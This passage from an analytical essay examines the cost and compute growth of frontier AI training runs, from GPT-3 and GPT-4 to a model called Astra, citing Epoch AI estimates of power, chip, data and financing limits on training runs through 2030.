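The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 multiplied the cost by about 160 but added only about $5 million. A company with a rich backer could spend that without much debate. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 added about $50 million, and the one from GPT-4 to Astra added about $600 million.

Cost rose about 11-fold both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to Astra, but compute rose 69-fold in the first step and only about 36-fold in the second. A dollar bought about six times as much computation for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, and about three times as much for Astra as for GPT-4, or six times if OpenAI used FP8. These comparisons are approximate because rental prices vary.

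Sites are harder to pay for than runs, because somebody has to commit the money before anyone knows how good the model will be. At $50,000 per chip, the 640,000 H100s in the earlier example would have cost about $32 billion, compared with OpenAI's 2024 revenue of about $3.7 billion. Getting the same compute from Blackwell GPUs would take about 3,600 racks at around $4 million each, or about $14 billion. The owner can use the site to run experiments and serve customers after the training run ends, so the run does not have to earn back the whole amount.

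Financing also makes growth less smooth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors who are unsure of their returns will invest in stages, funding a larger system and waiting to see what its models earn before deciding on the next one. Larger systems also take longer to go from first plans to finished product, so each round takes more time.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year while their compute has grown fivefold. At those rates, a run with a hundred times the compute costs about 36 times as much. GPT-4's training run cost $57 million, so one with a hundred times its compute would cost about $2 billion, and a further hundredfold increase would bring the cost to about $74 billion.

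### Not enough chips, or other plans for them?

Besides these physical and financial obstacles, some of the delay may come from how OpenAI chose to use the chips it had. It had shifted its effort towards post-training with GPT-5, and it needed chips to serve a fast-growing number of users.

One way to separate the two explanations is to compare OpenAI's whole stock of computing power with what a hundredfold increase over GPT-4 required. OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures into the equivalent number of H100s:

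| End of year | OpenAI's computing power (H100-equivalents) | Share a 95-day run would need in BF16 | Share it would need in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100,000 | 640% | 320% |
| 2024 | 400,000 | 160% | 80% |
| 2025 | 1.7 million | 38% | 19% |

At the end of 2023, OpenAI could not have trained a model with the next hundredfold increase in compute, even using every chip it had. A year later, it could have done so only by training in FP8 and leaving almost no chips for its users or researchers. By the end of 2025, it had enough chips, at least in theory.

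After that, choice is a stronger explanation. Astra's 100,000 Blackwell GPUs equal about 250,000 H100s, or 15% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. The share had probably fallen by the time the run finished, since OpenAI kept adding capacity. GPT-4.5 seems to have received a larger share, about 30% if it used 63,000 H100s in mid-2024, when OpenAI probably had around 200,000.

If OpenAI had given Astra 30% of its end-2025 capacity for three months, the model would have reached about 75 times GPT-4's compute in BF16, instead of 37. By this rough calculation, OpenAI's priorities account for a factor of about 2. That would also explain why training compute only about doubled each year between GPT-4.5 and Astra, while OpenAI's total capacity quadrupled during 2025.

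Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as the year before. Astra's pretraining, at a rental value of $650 million, would be little more than 1% of that. Even in 2024, OpenAI used most of its compute for experiments rather than for final training runs or for customers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

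The 1.7 million figure adds up chips of different ages at different sites, which may not all be usable in a single training run because a run needs chips that can exchange results quickly. OpenAI had already needed to spread GPT-4.5's training over several clusters. The stock of chips can therefore grow faster than the largest run it can support.

Even the choice to train a smaller model reflects a shortage of chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of GPU time had risen by about 30% that year. Another analysis from that month, listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, found that demand for running models was growing much faster than the supply of chips. A company that can sell every hour of chip time has to give up revenue to make a training run larger.

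Physical limits probably explain most of the delay up to the end of 2024. Since then, OpenAI could have reached a hundredfold increase sooner if it had been willing to train for longer or leave fewer chips for everything else.

### From 400,000 GPUs to 2030

OpenAI's next cluster should be large enough to end the uncertainty about this step. Jensen Huang wrote that 400,000 GPUs would come online next, as PC Gamer reported when Astra came out. If these are Blackwell GPUs and OpenAI uses all of them for a single run:

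400,000 chips × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 40% × 90 days ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about 150 times GPT-4's compute, or 300 times if the run uses FP8. OpenAI may well divide the cluster between several jobs, as it does with the rest of its chips. A run on a quarter of the cluster would be no larger than Astra's.

A training run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 900 times GPT-4's total, looks possible in 2028. OpenAI forecasts that its data centres will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. A run using 3 gigawatts would have roughly 1.2 million Blackwell GPUs, which could do that much computation in three months in FP8.

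Text may run short before then. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token may learn best from about 240 tokens per active parameter, 12 times the older rule of 20. At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, more than the roughly 240 trillion in the unfiltered Common Crawl archive. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 900 trillion. Developers can repeat their text up to about five times without losing much, but each later increase in compute makes the shortage worse.

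Epoch AI was more optimistic in 2024, when it concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is the amount the hundredfold convention assigns to a GPT-6. Epoch AI estimated how large a run each of several limits would allow:

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
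| Chips available for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the training process | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The delays in the last row arise because a model has to finish one batch of text before starting the next. Developers can put more text in each batch, but beyond a certain size the extra text teaches the model little. Epoch AI expected power to run out first and chips second.

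Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that FP8 would double that efficiency, and that runs would last three times as long. Together, these assumptions reduce the increase in power to about 200-fold, for a total of roughly 6 gigawatts. One of Epoch AI's examples relied on a run of more than 300 days, longer than the 8.6 months it later calculated as the best limit, though within that estimate's margin of error.

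Its lower estimate for data starts from the same 400 trillion tokens as the example in *Slowdown After 2028*, but allows a run about 15 times as large, mostly because it assumes 20 tokens per parameter instead of 240. A developer can then train a model with 20 trillion parameters on those tokens, which takes about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 240 tokens per parameter, the model has fewer than 2 trillion active parameters and uses far less compute.

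Epoch AI left open whether companies would invest the hundreds of billions of dollars that such a run would require. To get from Astra's estimated 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, compute would have to grow about 3.6-fold a year, faster than it has grown since GPT-4.

OpenAI and its rival Anthropic can keep growing quickly for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated that the two had 15–20% of working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their capacity each year while the world total triples, they will have around 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's chip supply. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require total investment in AI hardware, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

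The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs slow to that rate, a hundredfold increase will take five years.
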